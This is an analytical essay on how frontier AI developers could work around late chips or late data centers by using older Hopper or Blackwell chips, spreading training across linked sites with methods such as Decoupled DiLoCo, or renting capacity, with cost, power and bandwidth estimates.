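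Older chips may also be poor value once the main training run is over. Developers use most chips for several years, and much of that work is serving customers. According to SemiAnalysis, serving the model DeepSeek R1 in July 2026 cost 7 to 20 times as much on H100s as on GB200s, depending on how quickly users wanted answers. A cloud company that expects new chips in a few months therefore has good reason to wait. A developer racing to release a model may accept the higher cost, which would explain why OpenAI asked for Hopper chips.

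### Can the factory make enough of them?

Old and new chips may compete for the same wafers, packaging lines and memory. If they do, making more of one means making fewer of the other. This is less of a problem when a design flaw has stopped production of the new chip, because the wafers and memory meant for it become available.

Hopper was well placed to replace late Blackwell chips. University of Tübingen's *H100* lists the chip's manufacturing process as TSMC's 4N, and Blackwell uses a refined version of it. Much of Blackwell's extra speed comes from having two large dies instead of one, so the silicon for 100,000 B200s would be enough for roughly 200,000 H100s, which together have 88% of the B200s' speed. The two groups also need almost the same amount of memory in total, though H100s use an older type. The H200 uses the newer type but has 141 GB per chip, so it needs considerably more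 memory than Blackwell for the same speed.

Packaging was the harder constraint. Hopper uses an older packaging method, with a single slab of silicon as the base, and TSMC was already converting those lines to the method Blackwell needed. Patel and colleagues explained that without the conversion, the old lines would have been underused and Blackwell production would have grown even more slowly. But each converted line left less capacity for Hopper. Nvidia also planned a smaller Blackwell chip, the B200A, that could use the old packaging and would compete with Hopper for the remaining lines.

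New orders for old chips also take time to fill. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip in its model of Huawei's production. If Nvidia's chips take about as long, an order placed when the Blackwell news broke in August 2024 would have produced extra chips around January 2025. Buyers facing a three-month delay therefore have to rely mostly on chips already in stock or in production.

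Production of the older chips also winds down soon after production of the new ones ramps up. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January 2026, about a year after Blackwell began shipping in volume, the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue. A developer that waits to see how bad a delay becomes may find few older chips left to buy. The risk is greatest when a delay comes late in the transition, after the factory has converted its lines but before the new chips work properly.

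Blackwell could face different constraints as a replacement for Rubin. Rubin uses a newer TSMC process, so the two are made on separate wafer lines, but they rely on the same packaging capacity and the same few memory manufacturers.

### Power and floor space

Most new data centers have a fixed supply of power, so a site planned for new chips can't run enough old ones to match them. An H100 draws 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, so the same power can run 1.43 H100s for each planned B200. Matching the compute of one B200 takes 2.27 H100s, so the site delivers 63% of the planned compute.

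At the Phoenix site, 50,000 GB200s at 1,200 watts each would have drawn 60 megawatts, enough to power about 86,000 H100s. That many H100s are as fast as 34,000 GB200s, so if power was the limit, switching to Hopper would have reduced Microsoft and OpenAI's compute there by about a third. Nvidia's advertising suggests a larger loss. Mobile Europe's *NVIDIA's biggest customers reportedly delaying orders of Blackwell AI racks* repeats the company's claim that Blackwell can train the same model with a quarter of the chips and a quarter of the power. That comparison presumably also includes gains from faster links between chips and lower-precision arithmetic.

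Older chips may fill a building before they use all its power. A GB200 rack draws about 125 kilowatts, while a typical H100 rack held 16 chips and drew about 20 kilowatts. Phoenix would have needed about 700 racks for its Blackwell chips, but 86,000 H100s would fill around 5,400. Patel and colleagues note that some operators put twice as many H100s in a rack by leaving rows empty to improve airflow, but this reduces the number of racks more than the floor space. However, H100s can run in ordinary air-cooled buildings that can't cool a GB200 rack.

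If Rubin chips arrive late, Blackwell may not replace them as easily as older chips replaced Blackwell. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, according to Epoch AI. If training runs see even half that factor, or 2.7 times, a site that has to use Blackwell would get only about 37% of the compute it had planned for.

### How many chips can work on one run?

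A developer with enough money and electricity still has to make more than twice as many chips work together on one model. With 2.27 times as many chips and the same batch of data in each training step, each chip does only 44% as much work per step but still has to exchange results with the others. As the developer adds chips, they eventually spend more time moving data than calculating.

The obvious remedy is a larger batch, which gives every chip more to do. This works until the batch reaches the *critical batch size*, beyond which more data per step speeds up learning very little. A batch is a sample, and the model uses it to estimate which way to adjust its parameters. A small sample gives a noisy estimate, so more data helps a lot. Once the estimate is accurate, a larger sample mostly confirms it. A common approximation for the progress made in one step is

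progress = maximum progress × 1 / (1 + critical batch size / batch size).

At the critical batch size, a training step makes half of the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so each step uses twice as much compute but makes only 1.33 times as much progress.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) used this idea in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* to estimate how large a training run can become. They simulated three-month runs and searched for the most efficient way to divide the work among the chips. They counted a run as too large when its utilization fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Dense models use all of their parameters for every piece of text, while sparse models use only some of them.

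| Chip | Year introduced | Largest efficient run, dense model | Largest efficient run, sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 2020 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 | 2022 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The older A100 has a higher limit than the H100, though a developer needs about three times as many of them. The H100 calculates much faster, but its memory and network didn't speed up as much, so it runs short of data sooner. An older chip is therefore not necessarily worse for very large runs. But the V100, which is two generations older than the H100, has a limit about seven times lower than the H100's for dense models.

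Training runs are still well below these limits. The largest known model in late 2024 had taken about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. If training compute has grown fivefold each year since then, the largest runs would use about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2026, a sixteenth of the H100's limit for dense models, and would reach that limit around the middle of 2028 at the same rate. Longer runs raise the limit because fewer chips have to work at once. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the limit grows with the square of the running time, so a run of 7.5 months instead of three could be about six times as large.

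Above these limits, more chips still help, but less efficiently. At around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP they stop helping, because training steps have to follow one another and signals take time to travel between chips. By the usual rule, a model with N parameters trains on about 20N tokens (pieces of text), which takes 20N/B steps with a batch of B tokens. Each step goes forward and backward through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction. If each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, a model with 120 layers needs at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or about 4.3 milliseconds, per step. With batches of 4 million tokens, three months is enough time to train a model of about 400 trillion parameters, and adding chips would not make this faster.

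The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption about how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows in proportion to the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek's researchers had found faster growth, closer to the cube root, which would raise the H100's limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. A third estimate, by Zhang and colleagues, would put the limit at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The simulation also assumes that chips never fail. It is good evidence that data movement doesn't yet rule out using more of the older chips, but it can't reliably predict when data movement will.

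### Failures multiply with the number of chips

Hardware failures are a more immediate problem. If each chip fails independently, doubling the number of chips halves the average time between failures. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, most of them due to hardware. That averages one every 3.1 hours for the whole cluster, or one every 5.8 years per chip.

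At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an interruption every 30 minutes, and one of 227,000 chips every 13 minutes. After each interruption, the developer has to replace the faulty part, reload a saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since that copy. If this takes three minutes, the smaller cluster loses about 10% of its time and the larger one about 22%. The 227,000 H100s would then do about 14% less useful work than the 100,000 B200s they were supposed to match.

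Three minutes is a demanding target. Meta kept its cluster training more than 90% of the time, so it could have lost up to 19 minutes per interruption on average. With 227,000 chips, a developer that needed 19 minutes to recover from each interruption would make hardly any progress. To lose less time, it would need spare chips ready to take over, more frequent saves, and software that lets most of the cluster keep training when a few chips fail.

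New chips often fail more, though, which narrows the gap in interruptions. The early GB200 racks were unreliable enough that Nvidia recommended keeping at least one tray of chips per rack in reserve, according to Patel and colleagues. A tray holds four chips, or about 6% of a 72-chip rack. If each new chip fails 2.3 times as often as each old one, the two clusters have the same number of interruptions.

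### What Huawei's clusters show about weaker chips

US export controls have largely cut Chinese developers off from Nvidia's best chips, so China is a test case for relying on weaker ones for years. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips and reaches about 300 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, compared with 180 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200s. But it draws nearly four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware, so each operation takes more than twice as much electricity.

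Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, taken as a whole site, also gets only roughly a third as much compute from its power as GB200s would. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images that the campus had about 81,000 H100-equivalents and used 170 megawatts in August 2026. SemiAnalysis puts the power for a GB200, including its share of the other equipment, at 1.87 kilowatts. At that rate, 170 megawatts could run about 91,000 GB200s, or 230,000 H100-equivalents.

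Horinger has still grown quickly. It had 19,000 H100-equivalents when its first building opened in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026, which is about as fast as the record for a single site has grown, doubling every seven months. But xAI's Colossus already had 200,000 chips of the H100's class in March 2025. If the record was also doubling every seven months before then, it passed 81,000 in mid-2024, about two years before Horinger did. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would be much slower growth, although Huawei may add buildings that aren't yet under construction.

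So far, supply has limited Huawei more than the speed of its chips has. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia, and that they will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The main limit on production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The gap in speed is also growing. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is almost 7 times as fast as Huawei's at 4-bit precision, and by 2027 it will be about 17.5 times as fast. As the gap grows, a developer that relies on weaker chips for several years needs more of them each year to match one leading chip, which is much harder than getting through one late generation.

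Training on the Ascend chips has gone worse than expected from their speed alone. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, but only to serve users. Epoch AI blames unstable and poorly documented software for much of the reluctance to train on Chinese chips.

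A developer that falls back from Blackwell to Hopper avoids the software problem, because both chips run Nvidia's well-tested software and the developer's engineers have used Hopper for years. Huawei's experience is therefore better evidence about power and supply than about whether training on older chips will work.

### How much delay older chips absorb

The gain from this option is the number of old chips a developer gets for each new chip it planned to use. The maximum depends on what runs out first. The slack in the table is based on the same assumption as before, that speed per chip grows by a factor of 1.6 each year.

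| What limits the number of old chips | Gain | Slack for a late chip generation |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the site | 1.43 | 9.1 months |
| Budget | 1.6 | 12.0 months |
| Silicon set aside for the new chips | 2.0 | 17.7 months |
| No limit, enough to match the new chips | 2.27 | 20.9 months |

The budget row uses the cost of owning a GB200, and the other rows use the B200. Failures slightly reduce all of these figures. At the rates above, a site with fixed power would lose about 5% of its gain, cutting its slack from 9.1 months to about 8. If speed per chip grows by a factor of only 1.41 a year, the same site has 12.5 months of slack before accounting for failures.

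The Blackwell delay was manageable by comparison. A three-month delay requires about 12% more old chips than planned, and a five-month delay about 22%. Many developers could find enough power for the extra chips, and Hopper chips were still in production. The main obstacle would have been supply, because one buyer can increase its orders by a fifth much more easily than all buyers can at once.

These figures are averages over a developer's whole fleet, however. A developer that had planned its main run entirely on Blackwell chips in a new building with fixed power gets 63% of the planned compute from older chips, or about 60% after failures, even if the delay is only three months. When the Blackwell chips arrive, it also has to keep or sell the older ones.

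Older chips do little to make up for a late site. They can't run there either, and if power is scarce at other sites, they do less computation per watt than new chips. Installing the new chips meant for the late site in an existing building, in place of older ones, helps more. At the same power, replacing H100s with B200s raises compute by a factor of 1.59. For a developer whose existing sites hold only H100s, that would cover a site delay of about 4.3 months, minus the time the replacement takes. Older chips are useful mainly when only the late site's liquid cooling is missing. Air-cooled Hopper servers could then start work there while the developer waits, provided the building has enough floor space and airflow.

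## Can one training run be spread across several data centers?

When a large new site is late, a developer may already have enough chips for its next model, but in several places. Multi-site training doesn't add any chips, but it lets the developer use them together, so it doesn't need one finished site big enough for the whole run.

### How much data has to cross the link

The simplest method divides the data among sites, just as a cluster divides it among chips. At each step, every site uses its own full copy of the model to calculate a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change. The sites then exchange and average these gradients. The calculation is the same as at a single site, so the model should turn out equally good. The drawback is that chips spend time waiting for the exchange.

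Suppose two sites with 50,000 H100s each train a sparse model that has 1 trillion parameters and uses 100 billion of them for each token. The batch is 60 million tokens, about the largest that DeepSeek V3 used, and utilization is 40%. At six operations per active parameter per token, each step needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 6 × 10⁷ = 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which the 100,000 chips perform in 0.9 seconds. If each number in the gradient takes up two bytes, each site then has to send the other 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits.

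| Link speed in each direction | Time per exchange | Share of each step spent on the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 99.9% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 95% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 64% |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 15% |
| 360 terabits per second | 0.04 seconds | 5% |

The first row shows the speed of a business internet connection, which is far too slow for this purpose. Dedicated fiber is much faster. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes that one pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second. At that rate, two pairs would provide the 100 terabits per second in the table, and seven pairs would provide the 360. A standard cable holds 144 pairs.

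The distance between data centers matters less than the bandwidth. A signal in fiber travels 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds, so a round trip over that distance adds only about 1% to a 0.9-second training step.

The table assumes that the chips stop computing during the exchange, but much of the exchange can happen while they compute. The gradient for the model's last layers is ready first and can be sent while the chips are still computing gradients for the earlier layers. With perfect overlap, the two sites in the example would need only 18 terabits per second to lose no time. Sparse models make the exchange harder, though. Each token uses only a tenth of the parameters in this model, but the sites have to exchange gradients for all of them.

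### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind, reduces traffic between sites by letting each one train alone for many steps. Each site then calculates how its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes and treat the result as one large gradient. They apply it with momentum, so each update also continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. This produces much better models than simply averaging the sites' copies of the model.

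If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step, traffic falls by a factor of 100. In the example above, exchanges over a link of 10 terabits per second would take up less than 2% of the time instead of 64%. However, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the calculation is no longer the same as at a single site. Only experiments can show whether the resulting model is as good.

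A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them one at a time while training continues, which avoids a burst of traffic at each exchange. But the sites still have to wait for the slowest one, and a failure at one site can stop the others.

Google removed this dependence in April 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits the chips into groups, or *learners*, that each train at their own pace. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments of the model from the learners. It can proceed with fragments from only one learner, but it waits briefly for more if this won't hold up training. It combines the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends back an updated fragment to replace each learner's own version. A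 learner that has been offline for a long time copies its state from a healthy one and rejoins.

In the experiments, each learner exchanged one of 24 fragments at every step. With the same scheme, the trillion-parameter example would need about 740 gigabits per second in each direction, which fits in one channel of a single fiber pair.

The method also limits the damage from hardware failures, because a broken chip interrupts only its own learner. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can drop failed chips and carry on. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with 27%, the figure for a system without that ability.

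Even the 58% figure probably overstates how fragile conventional training is. While Meta was training Llama 3, each chip failed about once every 5.8 years on average. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation, and the two systems would reach roughly 97% and 85%.

Decoupled DiLoCo could be especially useful to a developer that starts training on time but has a site open late, because the late site can join the run already under way. One experiment tested this situation with a small model of 2 billion parameters, doubling the number of learners for parts of the run while keeping total compute the same. The run finished in 75% of the original time. A conventional run with the same extra chips took 102%, because copying the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients over longer distances used up all the time saved.

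### What developers have trained this way

Training frontier models across nearby buildings is already established practice. Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes training Gemini 1.0 Ultra in several data centers, with gradients exchanged at every step, but doesn't give the distances between them. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four, possibly all on one campus.

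Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that, since Llama 4, Meta has run training jobs on more than 100,000 chips across several buildings, with high utilization. Only 11.3% of the network traffic passes between buildings, because Meta keeps the most demanding exchanges inside each one. The slowest 1% of messages take at least 85 microseconds between buildings and at least 40 microseconds within a building.

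The evidence for longer distances comes from much smaller tests.

| Test | Model size | Chips | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | not given | over 100,000 | nearby buildings | high utilization, no exact figure |
| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 | 340 billion parameters | 3,072 | about 1,000 km | over 96% of single-site speed |
| Google DeepMind, Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion parameters | not given | four US regions | over 20 times as fast as exchanging at every step |

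Nvidia trained its model with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. Utilization fell only from 51% to 49%, which shows that a distance of 1,000 km is not a problem in itself. But the run used so few chips that the network didn't have to carry data very fast. If the batch was 10 million tokens, each step took about 13 seconds. On 100,000 chips, the same step would take 0.4 seconds, so the link would have to carry the same gradients about 33 times as fast. Nvidia also doesn't say how long the run lasted or how good the model was.

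Google's test used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The conventional method, which ran more than 20 times slower than Google's, is bound to do badly on links like these, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a developer with dedicated fiber would gain. The test does show that data centers can train a small model together over ordinary connections.

The best evidence on model quality comes from a model with 5 billion parameters that Douillard and colleagues trained on 1 trillion tokens. In runs without failures, it averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks with Decoupled DiLoCo and 70.1% with conventional training. On vision benchmarks, it scored 58.8% and 58.7%, respectively. Models of up to 9 billion parameters, trained on less data, also scored about the same with both methods.

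These results are convincing for small models. But the 5-billion-parameter run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and if training compute has stayed on trend, the largest runs of late 2026 use around 40,000 times as much. In these experiments, the method compared better with conventional training as models grew, which is encouraging, but nobody has published a test anywhere near the scale of the largest runs.

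Meta is cautious about such methods. Li and colleagues considered only techniques that leave the training calculation unchanged, which excludes DiLoCo, to avoid complicating the work of the people who tune and debug the models. They expect future runs to need millions of chips spread over several regions, but so far they have studied long-distance training using fiber spools of up to 500 km, models trained on at most 128 H100s, and simulations.

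They found that when the link between two clusters had only a sixteenth of the full bandwidth, a sparse model with 40 billion parameters trained 49% faster with different layers in each cluster than with a full copy in each. This matters for today's sparse models because, with the layers split, the clusters send each other the intermediate results for each token instead of gradients, and that traffic doesn't grow with the number of parameters the model leaves idle. For dense models with large batches, full copies worked better.

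Epoch AI says in a note on its data center rankings that clusters joining several campuses are uncommon and have been demonstrated only "at a sub-frontier scale". Training over hundreds of kilometers has been well tested, but there is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model this way. Developers may have done so without publishing it.

### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

To see how far the simple method could go, Epoch AI designed a run that would need 10 gigawatts of power, about eight times the planned size of the Abilene campus in Texas. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a data center near each. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would connect the data centers.

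The sites would hold about 51,000 racks of GB200 chips and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI assumed a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. It extrapolated a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments. At that batch size, training would take 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.

In each step, every link in the ring has to carry a gradient of about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. This takes 190 milliseconds at 6,000 terabits per second, and the signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Even if none of the exchange overlaps with computation, it lengthens each step by about 4.5%, which adds less than five days to the 100-day run.

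The network is cheap compared with everything else.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Burying and supplying the fiber | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Building the data centers | $90 billion |
| Racks of chips | $150 billion |

The conclusion depends heavily on the batch size. If batches could not exceed DeepSeek V3's 63 million tokens, the run would need 17 times as many steps, and each would last only 0.27 seconds. The same exchange would then lengthen the run by nearly 80% unless the sites overlapped it with computation. More fiber would shorten the delay, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time alone would add 9%. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens is a long extrapolation, and studies differ on how fast the critical batch size grows.

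The main advantage of spreading a training run across several data centers is that smaller sites are easier to power. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities are also wary of building for one enormous customer that might later leave. A developer that can train at several sites can build wherever power is available, which may prevent some delays.

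Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can supply enough power to one. Long links add points of failure, and every site has its own permits and regulators. A future training method might also need faster communication than long links can provide. Epoch AI expects runs above 10 gigawatts to be spread across several linked sites of up to a few gigawatts each.

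OpenAI is already spreading out its sites. The company had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Microsoft is now taking the neighboring site. Microsoft has said it is building a network for training across distant regions, and its Fairwater campuses, which OpenAI uses, appear to be part of that plan.

### Can linked sites keep up with the trend in 2027?

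The compute at the largest single site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. Around mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that no site would be meaningfully larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 then had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and continuing the trend would require 4 million by October 2027. If the largest site were still the same size by then, it would be below the trend by a factor of 3.6.

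The gap now looks smaller because Colossus 2 has kept growing. Epoch AI's data center directory puts it at 1.475 million in late 2026, almost exactly on the trend. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects 1.82 million by late February 2027, when the trend will be at 1.9 million. The flat stretch would therefore start around March and last until at least October, when Google's Goodnight site is due to reach 2 million. By then, the trend would be about 2.2 times Colossus 2's level, a lead of nearly eight months of growth.

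The return to trend that was expected afterward is now less likely. Epoch AI had counted partly on a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, but its *AI data centers updates* cut the campus's projected size in October from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million around the start of 2028, below the 5.2 million implied by the trend for that date.

OpenAI and Anthropic each use several large sites that they could in principle link. The table adds up the computing capacity of their main US sites, in thousands of H100-equivalents. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, and from the other Epoch AI data above. Some date from June.

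| Site | Latest estimate | Expected by October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019 | 1,019 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769 | 769 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 450 | 890 |
| Goodyear | 210 | 210 |
| Project Osmium | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 2,598 | 3,038 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| New Carlisle | 818 | 818 |
| Madison | 210 | 510 |
| Ridgeland | 170 | 630 |
| Lake Mariner | 293 | 293 |
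| Colossus 1 | 280 | 280 |
| Total | 1,771 | 2,531 |

By October 2027, OpenAI's five sites would have about 3 million H100-equivalents. Linking them would close 56% of the gap between Colossus 2 and the trend, leaving OpenAI less than three months behind the trend. A Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, could add 310,000 if it opens on schedule, but Epoch AI still listed it at zero capacity. OpenAI shares three of the five sites with Microsoft, so it may not be able to use all of their capacity.

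Anthropic's five sites would close about a third of the gap. Adding all of Colossus 2 would bring Anthropic's total to 4.4 million, which is above the trend. But Anthropic shares that site with SpaceXAI and the software company Cursor, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much each of them uses.

The 4 million figure is uncertain. When Epoch AI varied its data to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. At 2.3 times, the record would reach only about 3 million by October 2027, which OpenAI could match by linking its sites. A slower trend is plausible because some of the growth has come from more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site's power has doubled every ten months, compared with every seven months for computing capacity.

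Google may have more use for multi-site training than either company. Its fleet was almost as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data its largest site had only about 310,000 H100-equivalents. Google's sites around Omaha, Nebraska, had about 380,000 combined. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* treats these neighboring campuses as one cluster, as it does Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio. Linking neighboring campuses is much closer to what Google and Meta have already done than linking Texas to Georgia would be.

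### Does the largest run need more than one site?

If the largest data center stops growing, that limits training compute only if the largest run already uses the whole site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a single run doesn't necessarily use a whole data center. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at Abilene. If these were Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI's data suggest, they amount to at least 250,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what the site has now.

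How soon developers will need to link sites depends on how large training runs already are. If training compute grows fivefold a year from the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the largest known model in late 2024, the largest run in October 2027 will take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Abilene alone could do this in less than five months at 40% utilization. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Fivefold annual growth from there would bring the largest run to about 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by October 2027, which would take 18 months at Abilene, 10 months at Colossus 2, or 6 months at OpenAI's five linked sites.

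In the first case, OpenAI would not need to link sites before 2028. In the second, it probably would, because 18 months is about twice as long as the longest worthwhile training run. The truth may well be in between, because Grok 4 was unusually large for its time. Flat single-site capacity during 2027 is therefore weak evidence that growth in training compute will slow that year.

### What stands in the way

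If a developer orders a new long-distance fiber route only after learning that a site will be six months late, the fiber probably won't be ready in time. The route may cross several states, and Epoch AI expects the permits to be complicated, even though the fiber itself is cheap. The developer therefore needs links it has already planned or existing fiber it can lease. Decoupled DiLoCo would make leasing much easier because it needs so little bandwidth, but the developer would have to trust the method with its most expensive run. OpenAI would also need agreement from Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, and Microsoft, which owns those at the Fairwater sites.

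Networks are also less reliable over longer distances. Li and colleagues found that Meta's network lost data packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within buildings.

OpenAI's largest sites run mostly on Nvidia chips, but Anthropic uses three families of chips. New Carlisle has Amazon's Trainium2, Lake Mariner has Google's TPUs, and Colossus 1 and 2 have Nvidia chips. If sites with chips of different speeds exchange gradients at every step, the faster sites have to wait for the slower ones, unless the developer gives the faster sites a larger share of the data.

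Douillard and colleagues tested a mix of two types of TPU, one up to 18% slower than the other, and added another 10% of random variation in speed. When every learner had to wait for the others, the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. With the decoupled method it spent 100%, and the 2-billion-parameter model scored about the same on benchmarks. The decoupled method still waits briefly for slower learners, and without that wait the average vision score fell from 37% to 26%.

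This is good evidence that a training run can mix two generations of chips from one manufacturer. Combining Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips would be harder, since each needs its own version of the training software and small differences in how they round numbers could matter. None of the published tests described here tried it. Anthropic's three Amazon sites, which presumably all use Trainium, are easier to link and would have about 2 million H100-equivalents by October 2027.

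The chips at these sites already have other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 to serve customers and the other half for research and development, which includes experiments as well as training. If a developer keeps its largest site for training and serves customers from the others, the sites it would like to link are the busiest ones.

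**Batch size.** The critical batch size limits how far a developer can enlarge the batch as it links more sites. On a link of 100 terabits per second, doubling the chips at both sites in the opening example without enlarging the batch would raise the exchange from 15% to 26% of each step's time. A developer can add bandwidth to compensate, but each additional site helps less than the one before.

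### How much delay linked sites absorb

The gain from multi-site training is the capacity a developer can link divided by the capacity of its largest site. The table shows the slack for OpenAI's five sites and for Anthropic's three Amazon sites in October 2027, assuming as before that hardware grows 3.6 times a year. The "half available" rows assume the developer can use all of its largest site but only half of the others.

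| Sites | Linked capacity | Gain | Slack for a late site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all available | 3.0 million | 3.0 | 10.2 months |
| OpenAI, half available | 2.0 million | 2.0 | 6.4 months |
| Anthropic, all available | 2.0 million | 2.4 | 8.2 months |
| Anthropic, half available | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 5.0 months |

The "half available" rows are more realistic, but they still assume that the fiber is already in place. A 4% loss in speed, as in Nvidia's test, would reduce the slack by less than half a month. The slack shrinks further if the expansions at Fairwater Wisconsin, Madison and Ridgeland are late. Without the Wisconsin expansion, for example, OpenAI's figure falls from 6.4 months to 5.4.

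Linking sites barely helps when a chip generation is late, except by giving a developer more places to install older chips. Like a longer run, it is mostly a one-time gain. Once a developer trains on all of its sites together, its largest run can grow only as fast as its total compute, and a delay at any new site again leaves it with less compute than it planned for.

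## Can a developer rent the missing capacity?

A developer that is short of chips, or whose chips sit at sites it can't link, can rent capacity already running in someone else's data center. In May 2026 Anthropic rented a rival's whole site and expected to have more than 220,000 chips within a month. Ordering older chips or laying fiber between sites takes longer. But renting passes existing chips from one user to another, so it helps much more when a single developer has fallen behind than when the whole industry has.

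### What there is to rent

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, already rent most of their computing capacity, mainly from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Many of these contracts cover capacity that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom, for example, starts to deliver only in 2027. A late data center is as much a problem for a developer that rents it as for one that owns it. To make up for a delay, a developer needs capacity that is running now or will be within weeks.

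The large cloud companies have the most chips, spread over many regions (groups of data centers that each serve one part of the world). Neoclouds tend to rent out whole clusters, often to a single customer. Occasionally a rival developer has an entire site to spare.

For the main training run, the total number of chips available to rent matters less than how many of them share a fast network. A developer that rents 1,000 chips in each of 100 places would have to link all 100 sites, which makes such scattered chips nearly useless for a frontier training run. They can still serve customers, because each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of the model, and the copies don't have to communicate with each other.

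GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips at one site, and few providers have that many to rent in one place. Nscale, a British neocloud whose main customers are Microsoft and Anthropic, had only about 25,000 chips active in total at the end of August, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026).

Renting can save a lot of time where a suitable block of capacity exists. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data center, though SpaceX's own AI unit had the first cluster at Colossus 1 running in 122 days, inside an existing factory building, and the first at Colossus 2 in 91 days. New chips take time to install even in a finished building. In early 2025, CoreWeave needed about three months after receiving chips to start earning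 income from them, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks. At a site that is already running, the tenant mostly has to move its software and data.

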